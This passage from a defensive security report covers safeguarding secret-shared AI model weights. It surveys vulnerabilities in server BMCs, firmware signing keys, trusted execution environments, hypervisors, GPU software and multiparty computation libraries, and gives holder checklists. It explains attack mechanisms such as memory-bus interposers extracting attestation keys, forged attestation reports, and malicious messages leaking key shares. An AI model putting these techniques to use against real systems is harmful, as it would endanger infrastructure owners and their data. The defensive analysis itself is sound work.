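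The MegaRAC flaw came from one supplier. Moore, the chief executive of the security company runZero, searched more widely, using language models to look for flaws in 282 firmware versions from 40 vendors. Ordinary tools first unpacked the files and converted the machine code into a readable form. The models then listed possible flaws, tried to refute each one, and ruled out most of them. Moore tested the rest in software emulation and some of them on nine physical servers, and measured how common the affected devices were. The work used 38 billion tokens in about a month.

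It produced 123 confirmed findings across 31 vendors. Nine were critical, 14 were high, and 100 were medium, low or informational. Most required a valid login to exploit, but four chains of flaws, in firmware from three vendors, let an attacker become an administrator without one.

The scans show how much these flaws add to what an attacker could already do. The before-and-after figures cover the same devices, so the difference comes from new knowledge about those devices.

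| | Public internet | Internal company networks |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | 125,430 | 130,448 |
| Easy to break into without a login, using flaws already known | 2.0% | 8.3% |
| The same, with Moore's findings added | 22.9% | 29.2% |
| Reveals a password hash before login | 18.6% | 47.4% |

About 22 percent of the devices that answered on the internet were decoys, which Moore's scanner did not test. Excluding them raises the internet figure from 22.9 to about 29 percent, as high as on internal networks. A separate count by Moore that also includes weak and default passwords gives similar results, rising from 8 to 21 percent on the internet and from 12 to 30 percent on internal networks. Being on an internal network is therefore no sign that a BMC is secure.

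The last row of the table shows another kind of common flaw, one that comes from a specification. IPMI, an older protocol for managing servers, requires the BMC to send a password hash to anyone who gives a valid username. The hash is a scrambled form of the password, and an attacker who has it can test guesses without the BMC detecting them. All firmware that follows the specification has this weakness, whoever wrote it. Researchers have known about it since 2013, and NVIDIA still found it in AMI's firmware. SecurityBrief reports that researchers at Lava separately found 36,872 BMCs on the internet, nearly 25,000 of which gave out password hashes.

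Moore also found the same mistake in three codebases written by different teams. When an administrator opens an IPMI session, the two sides negotiate whether each message must carry a code proving that nobody has altered it. Even when the code was required, all three programs could carry out commands that arrived without it. An attacker still needed an open session, and for two of the three programs also had to be on the network path between the administrator and the BMC. Experiments with independently written programs have likewise found that separate teams sometimes make the same error.

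runZero's *Lights Out BMC Research* lists Dell iDRAC, HPE iLO, AMI MegaRAC, Supermicro's firmware and OpenBMC among the affected products, so an owner can't avoid the problem by switching brands. Running different firmware at each holder still helps when a flaw is specific to one product, but it may delay an attacker less than it once did. If a small team can search the firmware of 40 vendors in about a month, a well-funded attacker can search three holders' BMCs at once.

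An owner can have language models search the same files. Moore gave eight models one iLO 4 module with 12 known weaknesses. All eight found the same six, but two others were each found by only one model. A clean result from one model is therefore weak evidence that the firmware is sound.

### Signing keys that several makers have in common

Secure Boot depends on a master key called the Platform Key. Anyone with its private half and administrator rights on the server can change the list of software that the server trusts. Each device maker is supposed to create its own Platform Key. AMI's sample code for its main board firmware included a test key with "DO NOT TRUST" in its name, and many makers shipped products without replacing it.

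Binarly's *PKfail* (2024) found such untrusted keys in more than 10 percent of the tens of thousands of firmware images it had collected, covering almost 850 devices. One key appeared in products from Acer, Dell, Fujitsu, Gigabyte, Intel, Lenovo and Supermicro, including gaming laptops and server boards. Its private half had been on GitHub in a file with a four-character password. If three holders used servers from Dell, Lenovo and Supermicro, all three servers could therefore have trusted a key that anyone could download.

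Binarly then let the public submit firmware for checking. In the first two months, 791 of 10,095 images (7.8 percent) contained an untrusted key. *PKfail Two Months Later* (Pagani, 2024) traced some of these keys to Insyde and Phoenix, two other suppliers of board firmware, so checking for AMI's keys alone is not enough.

The disclosure had an effect. In *Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management*, Matrosov and Pagani (2025) found no affected devices among those released in the first months of 2025. Older servers keep the old key until someone replaces it.

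Some keys are much harder to replace. Intel's Boot Guard checks the main board's firmware before it runs, using a key whose hash the manufacturer permanently fuses into the hardware. Matrosov and Pagani found that Boot Guard keys leaked from the computer maker Clevo also protected 15 firmware images for Gigabyte devices. If a holder's server relies on a leaked Boot Guard key, the holder may in practice have to replace the board.

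PKfail lets an attacker who already has administrator rights on a server install software that starts before the operating system and survives its reinstallation. An owner should record a common Platform Key as a shared component, although an attacker would still need another way to get administrator rights on each server.

### Updates that the BMC checks badly

Signatures protect a BMC only if its firmware checks them properly. On some Supermicro boards, the BMC used a table inside each new firmware image to identify which parts the signature covered. An attacker with administrator access to the BMC could alter both the code and the table so that the signature still matched. The altered firmware would survive restarts and could give the attacker control of the server as well.

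NVIDIA's researchers found the original flaw, and Supermicro released a fix in January 2025. *Broken Trust* (Ivanov, 2025) describes how Binarly got past that fix and found a similar flaw on other boards. Supermicro fixed both in September, but Binarly got past those fixes in October. Supermicro released a third set of fixes in January 2026. The repair took a year and three rounds of updates (Matrosov and Pagani, 2026, *Broken Trust*), and during that time a holder could have installed every update promptly and still been vulnerable.

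One of the affected boards, the X13SEM-F, had a hardware root of trust, which is supposed to check the firmware before it runs. Ivanov altered the BMC's operating system kernel on this board, and the BMC still ran it, because at startup the board checked only the small program that loads the kernel. An operator therefore can't tell how much of the firmware a board checks just from a data sheet that lists a root of trust.

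The final fixes left some weaknesses. Supermicro did not replace the signing keys, so the old, flawed firmware versions still have valid signatures. Other changes currently stop an attacker from reinstalling those versions, but Matrosov and Pagani warn that reinstalling them could become possible again. On the X13SEM-F, Supermicro also moved the new check to a less protected part of the BMC, where an intruder with full control of the BMC's operating system could bypass it.

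Some BMC files have no signature. Moore found a product that restored its settings from an unsigned archive. An administrator could use a prepared archive to make the BMC run extra code at every start, and a factory reset did not remove that code. Checking only the firmware would miss the code, because the firmware had not changed.

### OpenBMC

Many server makers are moving to the open-source OpenBMC. Moore expects it to become the standard and lists Supermicro, Dell, Nvidia and H3C among its users, along with the largest cloud companies.

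OpenBMC's main advantage for a share holder is that anyone can read its code. NVIDIA's researchers had to reconstruct AMI's program from a device image before they could find its 18 flaws. With OpenBMC, a holder can hire reviewers, remove functions it does not need and, if its hardware allows, install a fix without waiting for two companies to pass it on. The owner can also compare the holders' versions line by line.

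Open code can still contain serious flaws. In 2021 Google's security researchers found one rated 10 out of 10 for severity, which let an attacker gain administrator access by manipulating how an IPMI session begins. Moore's 2026 findings include new ones. Server makers also add their own code to OpenBMC, so a holder that reviews only the public version will miss that code.

OpenBMC's popularity is a drawback for secret-shared weights. If three holders switch from AMI, Dell and Supermicro firmware to OpenBMC, each may have a better BMC than before, but all three now share a codebase. As with any shared component, the number of holders that can safely use it depends on the threshold. If the only suitable GPU servers come with OpenBMC, the owner should treat it as a component whose compromise could by itself break the scheme, and rely more on closed management networks and encrypted memory.

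### What each holder should check and prove

A holder should secure the management network first, because doing so can keep attackers away from flaws that nobody has found yet. On many servers, the baseboard management controller (BMC) can use the same network port as the server itself, which can expose the BMC to everyone who can reach the server. On several brands, a single command switches the BMC to the shared port, so a separate cable does not prove that the networks are separate. A holder should check the setting, test the connection and, where possible, put each BMC on its own network segment so that an intruder on one cannot attack the next.

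Moore recommends turning IPMI off and using Redfish, the newer web-based protocol for managing servers. This removes the password hash problem and many of the newly found problems. It would not have protected servers against the MegaRAC flaw, which was in AMI's implementation of Redfish, so the network restrictions need to cover Redfish too.

The holder should verify the installed firmware from outside the BMC, since an implant can report a false version number. A technician can read the flash chip with an external device and compare its contents with the manufacturer's firmware file. The settings stored on the chip will differ from server to server, and someone has to explain each difference because it may be an implant. Checking a random sample of servers could reveal a widespread implant, but a thief may need only one compromised server, so the holder should check every server that will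 load the share. Nvidia's newest racks each contain dozens of BMCs, which is a good reason to keep the share on as few machines as possible.

The owner can use the following checklist for each holder.

| Check | What the holder does | Evidence for the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Management network | Connects each BMC through its own port to a network that other holders and office computers cannot reach | Network rules, and scans from the internet, the office network and a neighbouring server |
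| Logins and services | Turns off IPMI and the password-free connection from the server, and gives every BMC its own username and password | Exported settings, and a scan in which IPMI does not answer |
| Firmware origin | Identifies who wrote the BMC and main board firmware, and which versions are running | The firmware files, their hashes and a statement from the server maker naming its suppliers |
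| Signing keys | Extracts the public keys from both kinds of firmware and looks for test keys and leaked keys | Key fingerprints, which the owner compares across holders |
| Hardware root of trust | Has a laboratory try altered and outdated firmware on a spare board of the same model | The laboratory's report, with the parts of the firmware that the hardware checks |
| Installed firmware | Reads the flash chips with an external device before the first share arrives and after every repair | A comparison with the maker's files, with an explanation of each difference |
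| Access to memory | Finds out whether this BMC model can read or write main memory, and turns on the IOMMU | The maker's written answer and the server's startup log |
| Restarts | Withholds the share's decryption key until someone has explained the restart | A log of restarts and key releases, on a machine that the BMC cannot reach |

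## Checking processors, hypervisors and confidential computing

Confidential computing means running programs inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). It is a holder's main defence once an intruder controls the host, for example through its BMC. It can also be a weakness that several holders share, because only a few companies make the processors and GPUs that support it.

### How a TEE keeps a share from its host

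On current servers, a TEE usually protects a whole virtual machine, as Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP do. Intel's older SGX protects individual programs. The processor encrypts the protected machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor never receives, and decrypts the data only inside the chip.

Attestation lets the owner check this protection before handing over a share. A typical sequence has four steps:

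1. The processor calculates a hash of the software that the protected virtual machine starts with.
2. It signs a report containing this hash and its own firmware version, using a key that only a genuine chip should have.
3. The owner's key server checks the signature against Intel's or AMD's certificates and compares the hash with that of the approved MPC program.
4. If both are correct, the key server sends the key that decrypts the share, encrypted so that only this virtual machine can read it.

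Someone who has taken over the host can then stop the service but can't read the share. This protection depends on the signing key in step 2. An attacker who has such a key can sign a report for a machine with no protection, and the key server may then send that machine the share's decryption key.

Nvidia's GPU confidential computing extends the protected area from the processor to the GPU and requires a processor TEE. Nvidia has published few specifications, so *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the design from intercepted traffic between the driver and an H100. The driver runs inside the protected virtual machine and agrees on secret keys with a small processor on the GPU. Each side encrypts data before putting it in a buffer that the host can see, and the other side decrypts it. The GPU also signs its own attestation report, which contains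 up to 64 measurements of its firmware and settings.

The researchers ran a program on the host that read 4.2 million positions in the GPU's control registers. It still got values from 1,042 of them, and Nvidia has not documented what most of these do. The host could also see and alter some of the bookkeeping around commands to the GPU, though not the encrypted commands themselves. For a share holder, the GPU's dependence on the processor is more serious than these gaps. The protected virtual machine has full rights to configure the GPU, so anyone who breaks into it can also reach the share on the GPU. A holder with an Intel TEE and an Nvidia TEE therefore does not have two independent barriers.

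Sources differ on whether the GPU encrypts its own memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the H100 encrypts neither its memory nor the direct links between GPUs, and that the newer B100 encrypts both. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) also describes weights in a B200's memory as encrypted, but its detailed list of what the system encrypts includes only copies, commands and links between GPUs. A holder should get a written answer from Nvidia for its exact GPU model. Even unencrypted GPU memory would be hard to tap, because it sits inside the same package as the chip.

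Confidential computing slows ordinary workloads only slightly. Asad and Grunseid, who work for a confidential computing company, measured a speed loss of 1 to 3 percent on well-configured B200 servers and 30 to 40 percent on badly configured ones. MPC may slow down more because it moves far more data. In Asad and Grunseid's tests, the encrypted path to one GPU carried about 10 gigabytes a second. At that rate, moving the 160 gigabytes of random material from the largest FuseFSS test would take 16 seconds, longer than the whole test took without that encryption.

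### TEE.fail

*TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, showed in October 2025 that a hobbyist can obtain an attestation key. The researchers put an interposer, a small circuit board, between a server's DDR5 memory module and its slot, and recorded the traffic with an outdated logic analyser. They could build the interposer with tweezers and a simple soldering iron. The equipment cost less than $1,000, compared with an earlier estimate of $170,000.

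The attacker needs full control of the server's operating system as well as physical access to the machine. The interposer could observe only one memory channel, so the researchers changed the operating system's kernel to place the data they wanted on that channel. A data centre employee or the server's owner could have both kinds of access.

On an Intel server, the researchers extracted the key that Intel's own software uses to authenticate all of that machine's SGX and TDX reports. With this key, they could sign reports for programs running on any computer, with or without a TEE. Intel's attestation rated the machine as fully up to date, so the holder could not have prevented the attack by installing updates.

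Researchers used a device on the memory bus to extract signing keys from the cryptographic library OpenSSL while it ran in a protected virtual machine on Zen 5, AMD's newest processor generation. Zen 5 has a feature that stops the hypervisor from reading encrypted memory, but it does not stop a device on the memory bus from doing so. The AMD result was narrower than the Intel one because the keys belonged to a program, not to AMD's attestation system.

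Researchers got past Nvidia's attestation without having to break the GPU. They combined a forged Intel report with a genuine Nvidia report from a different computer, and the software they tested accepted the two as one protected machine. Workloads then ran without any TEE protection. An owner who relied on the same checks could receive two valid-looking reports and send a share to an ordinary server.

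Two attacks on older DDR4 memory, WireTap and Battering RAM, preceded TEE.fail by a few weeks. WireTap also recorded traffic, and Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) describes the DDR5 attack as an extension of WireTap. Battering RAM used an active device that made two memory addresses lead to the same place, so an attacker could reach protected data through the unprotected address.

| | WireTap | Battering RAM | TEE.fail |
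|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5 |
| What the device does | Records traffic | Redirects addresses | Records traffic |
| Protection it defeats | Intel SGX | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP |
| Intel processors | 3rd-generation Xeon | 3rd-generation Xeon | 4th- and 5th-generation Xeon, and Xeon 6 |
| What the attacker gains | Attestation keys | Access to protected memory, including attestation keys on Intel | Intel attestation keys, and keys of programs on AMD |

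Intel (2025) points out that its 5th-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors have an integrity mode that adds protection against redirected addresses. The mode detects altered memory, so it does not protect against a device that only reads memory traffic.

### Why one technique works on Intel and AMD

Intel and AMD both chose deterministic memory encryption, which means that the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted data as long as the key stays the same. Suppose a program stores "yes" at some address, then "no", then "yes" again. Someone watching the memory bus can tell that the first and third values are equal without decrypting either. An attacker who knows that the first value was "yes" can then recognize every later "yes" at that address.

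A share is harder to read this way than most data because it consists of random numbers. The encryption works on blocks of 16 bytes, each holding two 64-bit share values, and a dictionary of all possible blocks would be too large to build. The cryptographic keys on the same server are easier targets. Programs often calculate with a key in small steps, and each step can have few enough possible results to list in a dictionary. An attacker who gets the key that decrypts the share on disk does not need to read the share from memory.

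Intel's older SGX for personal computers changed the encryption with every write, but protected at most 512 megabytes. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel dropped this feature from the server version so that it could protect up to a terabyte. Intel has indicated that it can't change the encryption of existing processors with an update. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) concludes that waiting for a robust hardware fix is unrealistic for now.

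Giving one holder an Intel processor and another an AMD processor therefore does not protect against interposers. The two companies developed their designs separately but ended up with the same weakness, as the BMC makers did with message codes. The inventory needs a row for the type of memory encryption, with the same entry for Intel's and AMD's current server TEEs. Combining TEEs from several makers, as Signal does, helps against flaws in one maker's product, but much less against a design choice they all made.

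### When the makers' reply holds

Intel and AMD both answered that physical attacks are outside these products' threat models, the lists of attackers the products are designed to resist. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigation. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* gives the same answer to a report of an attack through redirected addresses. Intel did not issue a CVE, the standard public identifier for a flaw, for WireTap or Battering RAM, so a holder that searches only CVE databases will miss them.

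Secret sharing makes this reply more acceptable than it is for most users of TEEs. A dishonest holder who puts an interposer in its own server gets only its own share, which is useless without the others. With a threshold of three, an attacker would need someone with physical access at each of three holders, and each visit would risk discovery. The visits could be short, though. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, estimates that the attack takes 15 minutes.

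This reasoning fails if the holders rent space in the same data centre, where one technician could reach all of their servers. It also fails if the owner's key server accepts a report from any genuine Intel processor. An attacker could then buy a server, extract its attestation key and use it to impersonate protected machines at several holders without visiting any of them. The physical work would be the same for three shares as for one, though the attacker would still have to send the key server a request in each holder's name, for example with stolen logins.

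The owner can reject attestation keys from an attacker's own server by accepting only listed processors. The processor maker's certificates tie each processor's unique identifier to its attestation key. Sakurai's TEE Anchor lets the organisation that runs a server sign its processor's identifier, and the verifier then compares the signed identifier with the one in the attestation evidence. This comparison added about 5 milliseconds in tests on Intel systems. Intel offers a similar scheme for its own processors, and AMD has one intended for cloud companies. The owner should keep a second list for GPUs, because in the TEE.fail experiment the Nvidia report came from a genuine GPU in the wrong computer.

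A list doesn't help if the attacker has already extracted a listed processor's key. TEE Anchor assumes that attackers can't physically reach the organisation's machines, so the owner still has to inspect the sites and find out who can open the servers.

Owners should also check which other attacks a processor maker excludes from its threat model. AMD's *SNPeek* places known side-channel techniques outside the SEV-SNP threat model, even though a malicious hypervisor can use them without physical access to the server. These techniques infer secrets from traces such as timing. MPC arithmetic mostly performs the same operations whatever the share's values, which limits what these traces reveal, but the code that handles keys needs checking. Makers sometimes fix attacks they exclude. For example, AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists updates from 2 December 2025 against an attack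 that requires physical access.

### Flaws in one maker's processors

In *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, Goodin (2025) describes trusted execution environments (TEEs) as able to withstand an intruder who controls the operating system but vulnerable to cheap physical attacks. Several AMD flaws show that an intruder with this control can sometimes defeat a TEE too.

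The best documented vulnerability is CVE-2024-56161, also called EntrySign. AMD processors accept updates to their microcode (internal instructions) only if the updates have a valid signature. The signature check used a weak hash function, so Google's researchers could make their own updates that passed it. To defeat SEV-SNP this way, an attacker needs administrator rights on the host, outside any virtual machine. In Google's demonstration, an altered processor returned the number 4 whenever a program asked it for a random number. The processor also marked the number as invalid, so that correctly written programs would reject it.

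*AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (Solar Designer, 2025) reproduces Google's timeline. Google reported the flaw on 25 September 2024, AMD gave its customers a fix on 17 December, and the two companies disclosed the flaw on 3 February 2025, 131 days after the report. Notes for an Asus firmware update had already mentioned it publicly in January.

The first disclosure covered Zen 1 to Zen 4. AMD added Zen 5 to the list of affected processors on 7 April 2025 and planned to release a fix for EPYC 9005 servers that month. A holder that had bought the newest processors to escape the flaw would have been vulnerable for at least two more months without knowing it. Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026) warns that operating system updates can't fully fix the flaw without new board firmware from the server's maker.

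An owner can normally check the repair through attestation. According to AMD, the firmware version in the attestation report should be at least 0x18 for EPYC 7003 processors and 0x17 for EPYC 9004. But this check is no longer reliable on the EPYC 7003. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) used only software to extract the secret from which these processors derive their attestation keys. An attacker with that secret can sign a report for any firmware version, even one the processor isn't running. The attacker needs control of the host and has to replace the board's firmware, which the researchers did through the server's BMC.

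The attack has two parts. The first uses a flaw in code that AMD built permanently into the chip, so an owner should treat attestation from an EPYC 7003 as weak evidence and preferably keep shares off these processors. AMD published a notice about the first part on 12 May 2026, but told the researchers that the second needed no action because it depended on the first.

AMD processors have had other flaws of this type. AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* describes CVE-2025-29943, a flaw that could let a malicious hypervisor corrupt a protected virtual machine's working data. AMD has released mitigations for it. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* reports on Fabricked, an attack in which altered board firmware left the processor's memory routing open to changes after SEV-SNP had started. A malicious cloud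 company could use this attack to read protected memory and forge attestation reports.

None of these four attacks works on Intel processors, so using both AMD and Intel processors reduces the number of holders that each attack exposes. Intel's TDX has had software flaws too, and a longer list of published AMD attacks does not prove that Intel's processors are safer.

### Flaws in hypervisors and Nvidia's software

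An attacker can also start from a virtual machine rented on the same server as the share holder, as with Januscape, a flaw in the KVM hypervisor. VMware's ESXi hypervisor has had similar flaws. Broadcom, which owns VMware, patched three of them in versions 7.0 and 8.0 on 4 March 2025, including CVE-2025-22224. Someone with administrator rights in a virtual machine could combine the three to take over the host, and attackers were already using them when the patch came out.

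A sound TEE makes these flaws less dangerous. Suppose A and B both use KVM on AMD processors, and the threshold is two. Without TEEs, a KVM flaw alone could expose both shares. With SEV-SNP, the attacker must also defeat AMD's protection, for example through the microcode flaw on unpatched servers. The smallest cut set therefore grows from one component to two. The attacker could still replace the KVM flaw with any other route to administrator rights, such as a flaw in the BMC.

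A TEE gives much less protection against flaws in Nvidia's driver and tools, because a holder normally runs them inside the protected virtual machine. In July 2025 Nvidia fixed CVE-2025-23266 in its Container Toolkit, which gives containers (packaged programs with their own files) access to the GPU. In all versions up to 1.17.7, a malicious container could take over the machine that ran it. Researchers from the security company Wiz had demonstrated the flaw at a hacking contest in May. If that machine is the protected virtual machine, its encryption does not protect the share from the attacker.

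Nvidia's open-source Linux driver has also had flaws. In October 2025 Nvidia fixed two of them, CVE-2025-23280 and CVE-2025-23300, after the security company Quarkslab showed that an ordinary program could use them to read and write the operating system's memory. A holder that runs only its own programs is safe from other tenants in both cases, but if three holders download the same altered container, the attacker would get into all three.

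Some Nvidia software can also be attacked over the network. In August 2025 the company fixed a chain of flaws in Triton, its program for serving AI models, that could let an attacker without a login take over the server. The fix came in version 25.07, less than three months after Wiz reported the flaws. An MPC program may not need Triton, and a holder can avoid Triton's flaws by not installing it.

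### What the attacker needs for each flaw

The table below sorts the main cases by the access an attacker needs, because that access largely determines whether the attacker can repeat the attack at several holders.

| Access needed | Flaw | Affected products | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical access and control of the operating system | WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail | Intel and AMD server TEEs | No general fix planned |
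| Administrator rights on the host | CVE-2024-56161 | AMD EPYC 7001 to 9005 | December 2024; planned for April 2025 on EPYC 9005 |
| Administrator rights on the host | Shen and Qin's attack | AMD EPYC 7003 | AMD saw no need for action on the second part |
| A virtual machine on the same server | CVE-2025-22224 | VMware ESXi 7.0 and 8.0 | March 2025 |
| A virtual machine on the same server | Januscape | KVM on Intel and AMD | Public since July 2026 |
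| A malicious container on the server | CVE-2025-23266 | Nvidia Container Toolkit up to 1.17.7 | July 2025 |
| A network connection | Triton flaws | Triton before 25.07 | August 2025 |

Physical attacks are the hardest to repeat across servers, provided that the owner accepts only listed processors and the holders use separate sites. An attacker can use a flaw that needs administrator rights on as many servers as they can get those rights on. For example, the MegaRAC flaw allowed attackers to create administrator accounts on BMCs over the network. An attacker who did this on three servers could then use the AMD microcode flaw on all three without visiting any of them.

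An attacker can use a tenant flaw against every holder if they can rent space on each holder's servers. A holder can prevent this by renting or owning whole machines, which is often practical because MPC on a large model would probably need all of a server's GPUs anyway. Network flaws are the easiest to use against many holders, since an attacker can try one on every holder within minutes of learning about it.

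### Questions for each share holder

A reviewer should ask each holder the following questions and compare their answers. The reviewer should treat any answer that a holder can't support with evidence as "unknown".

**Processor**

- Which processor model and firmware version does each server use, and does the attestation report confirm them? An EPYC 7003 needs other evidence, because an attacker may have forged its report.
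- Which attacks does the maker exclude from its threat model, and what does the holder do about each of them?
- Does the owner's key server accept only listed processors and GPUs, and how quickly can the owner remove one from the list?
- Who can open the servers, and can any of these people also log in as an administrator or enter another holder's site?

**Hypervisor**

- Can anyone else run a virtual machine on the same server, now or after a hardware failure forces the holder to move?
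- If an attacker took over the hypervisor, which further flaw would they need to read the share, and which other holders would have the same flaw?
- How many days did the holder take to install its last three hypervisor and board firmware fixes, counted from the day the flaw became public?

**GPU stack**

- Does this GPU model encrypt its memory and its links to other GPUs, and has the holder turned confidential computing on?
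- What proves that the GPU report and the processor report come from the same server?
- Which versions of the driver and container tools run inside the protected virtual machine, and could the holder remove any of them?
- Who builds the container that runs the MPC program, and do other holders download it from the same place?

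## Checking the secure computation software and its random numbers

Share holders with different processors, GPUs and BMCs often still run the same MPC program. Even a small language model can require more than a thousand rounds of messages, and every server has to interpret each message the same way. This is easiest if they all use the same library. A TEE does not protect the share from flaws in the MPC program, because the program runs inside the TEE.

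An attacker has to exploit a BMC flaw on each server in turn, but may need to break into only one server to exploit a flaw in the MPC program. Some MPC flaws let one dishonest holder, or an intruder on its server, work out the other holders' secrets from the protocol's messages.

MP-SPDZ's *Security Fixes* lists repaired flaws in MP-SPDZ, a widely used MPC library. Three of them show what can go wrong:

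- **A skipped check.** A variable recorded whether a protocol had to withstand cheating. It was wrong for a few types of share, so the program left out a check when it shuffled data.
- **Malformed input.** A server normally announces a message's length so that the receiver can reserve memory for it. In some places, a dishonest server could send data that overflowed this memory, a kind of bug that sometimes lets the sender run its own code on the receiver.
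- **A leak in messages.** The program miscounted some of its stored random numbers and could have used them twice.

The third flaw matters because the holders use random numbers to mask the weights in the messages they send. Suppose they use the same random number, 4, to mask the weights 7 and 4. Every holder then sees 7 − 4 = 3 and 4 − 4 = 0, and learns that the weights differ by 3. Restoring a server from a backup can cause the same problem by bringing back random numbers that the server has already used, so a holder should delete those numbers before restarting the program.

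A builder can look for the first two kinds of flaw with a test server that alters one field of one message at a time. The other servers should reject every altered message or stop the run.

### How mature the libraries are

The documentation of the main libraries for neural networks does not present them as ready to guard valuable weights. MP-SPDZ's *Getting Started* describes the library's main purpose as comparing the speed of protocols, and warns that the software has not necessarily had the security review that critical software needs. The library also has a build setting called INSECURE for some speed tests, and a holder should confirm that its copy was built without this setting.

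CrypTen, from Meta's AI researchers, assumes that all parties follow the protocol. CrypTen's *Secure Machine Learning* says the software needs additional safeguards before production use. SecretFlow's *SPU* describes a system focused on "provable" security. SecretFlow warns against using the bundled demonstration module in production, but this warning does not cover the rest of the system. An owner considering SPU should ask which version an outside auditor has examined, since a proof about a protocol does not show that the code follows it.

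An independent study, *Rushing at SPDZ* (Kyster, Nielsen and colleagues, 2025), examined three open-source libraries that implement SPDZ, a protocol meant to protect secrets even if only one party is honest. It concluded that open-source MPC had "no production-ready code". In two of the three libraries, running several calculations at once could leak the key that the parties use to detect tampering. An attacker could then falsify results and sometimes learn private inputs. One of the two, MP-SPDZ, has since been repaired. An owner who had picked two of the three libraries at random would have had a one in three chance of getting this flaw in both. All three libraries also had other problems.

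### BitForge and TSSHOCK

Cryptocurrency wallets provide the best evidence of how MPC software fails when there is money to steal. In threshold signing, several parties hold shares of the key that authorises payments, and they sign together without reconstructing it. The mathematics differs from that of neural networks, but in both cases nobody with fewer than the threshold number of shares should learn the secret.

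In August 2023, the wallet company Fireblocks disclosed flaws that broke this promise. They involved three signing protocols, GG18, GG20 and Lindell17. Fireblocks' *BitForge* reports more than 15 affected wallet providers, blockchains and open-source projects.

In GG18 and GG20, each party publishes a large number that should be the product of two large primes. The protocols did not make parties prove that their numbers had this form, so a dishonest party could use a number with small factors and learn part of another party's share during signing. An attacker could recover the whole key after 16 signatures in some products, but might have needed a billion in others. The fix was to require the proof.

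Some products implemented Lindell17 incorrectly. The original paper requires the parties to stop after a failed signature, but these products continued, and each attempt leaked a little of the key. An attacker needed about 200 attempts to recover it. *Practical Key-Extraction Attacks in Leading MPC Wallets* (Makriyannis, Yomtov and Galansky, 2023) also describes an attack on one implementation that needed only one signature. Fireblocks' *Welcome to the BitForge Status Checker* lists Coinbase and Zengo among the vendors that confirmed repairs.

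The security company Verichains published TSSHOCK in the same month. Verichains (2023) names nine affected projects, five of which used BNB Chain's tss-lib library or modified copies of it. In most cases, one dishonest party could recover the key after one or two signatures.

The flaw in tss-lib was that it joined numbers with a dollar sign before hashing them, so the pair "a$" and "b" produced the same text as "a" and "$b". A cheater could choose between such readings after seeing the challenge in a proof, and so pass a check with false numbers. The fix is to join the values in a way that allows only one reading.

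Kudelski Security had reported this weakness in 2019 after an audit but rated it low severity, and the first repair was incomplete. Kudelski found it again when it audited another company's copy. An owner should therefore read the minor findings in an audit report too, and check whether anyone tested the repairs.

By the time of publication, BNB Chain and several others had fixed their code. Axelar had not, but said that its network did not use the affected function. Verichains could not reach the owner of ING Bank's library, and ZenGo no longer maintained its own. Verichains lists Swingby as fixed in one place and unfixed in another. Verichains also advised users of affected wallets to create new keys and move their money, because someone might already have copied the old keys, but the owner of stolen weights has no equivalent remedy.

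### A theft from old code

On 15 May 2026, a thief took about $10.7 million from one of five vaults belonging to THORChain, a network for exchanging cryptocurrencies, according to THORChain (2026). The thief had joined the network two days earlier as an ordinary operator.

A later analysis by THORChain (2026) traces the theft to three weaknesses in its old copy of tss-lib. First, the software did not check that a published number had the right form. On its own, this weakness had about a 1 in 131,000 chance of leaking anything useful in each signing session. The second weakness let the thief pass a check with a number they chose, and the third was a random mask too small to hide the value behind it. Together, the three weaknesses made the leak reliable. The thief made 864 signing attempts fail, collected a little of the other operators' shares each time, and eventually recovered the whole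 key.

BNB Chain had fixed two of these weaknesses in 2023 and the third in 2024. THORChain had not adopted the fixes, because nobody knew of a practical attack on its version. A share holder should install such fixes even if each flaw seems harmless, since few teams can predict how an attacker might combine the flaws.

Repeated failures can also be a sign of an attack. Trail of Bits' *Don't overextend your Oblivious Transfer* (2023) describes another attack on threshold signing, in which a dishonest party repeatedly makes the protocol stop. It recommends punishing or excluding that party. With only a few share holders, it's safer to halt the service after several unexplained failures and find out which server caused them. Watching for failures would not have caught TSSHOCK, because signing continued normally during that attack.

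### Flaws in the protocol and flaws in the code

A second implementation protects against one team's coding mistakes but not against a mistake in the protocol, because both teams will reproduce it. Fireblocks found the GG18 and GG20 flaw in the protocols' published pseudocode and advised treating every product that followed the protocols as vulnerable.

A similar flaw affects protocols designed for uses such as private machine learning. *When Trying to Catch Cheaters Breaks the MPC* (Brüggemann and Schneider, 2026) describes attacks on Trident, Fantastic Four and Quad, which are four-party protocols meant to withstand one dishonest party. In these protocols, two parties can calculate the same message, so one sends it and the other sends a hash that the receiver uses to check it. To save time, the parties do all these checks together at the end.

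A cheater can exploit the delay. In a simplified example, the cheater sends A a wrong number, so that A calculates (x + 1) × y while B correctly calculates x × y. Both results carry the same random mask, so the difference between them is y, which could be a secret weight. B sends only a hash, so the cheater may have to guess y and test the guess. The final check detects the cheating, but only after the cheater has learned something about y.

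The original security proofs didn't cover this flaw because they applied to a slower version without the delayed checks. The flaw affected MP-SPDZ, HPMPC and Orq, and the maintainers of all three fixed it before Brüggemann and Schneider published the attack. In the repaired version, the parties run one joint check that reveals only whether something went wrong.

| Case | Where the mistake was | Who had it | Fix |
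|---|---|---|---|
| BitForge, GG18 and GG20 | Protocol | Products that followed the published protocols | Add the missing proofs |
| BitForge, Lindell17 | Code | Products that continued after a failed signature | Stop after a failure |
| TSSHOCK, joined numbers | Code | tss-lib, four modified copies and Taurus's library | Join the values unambiguously |
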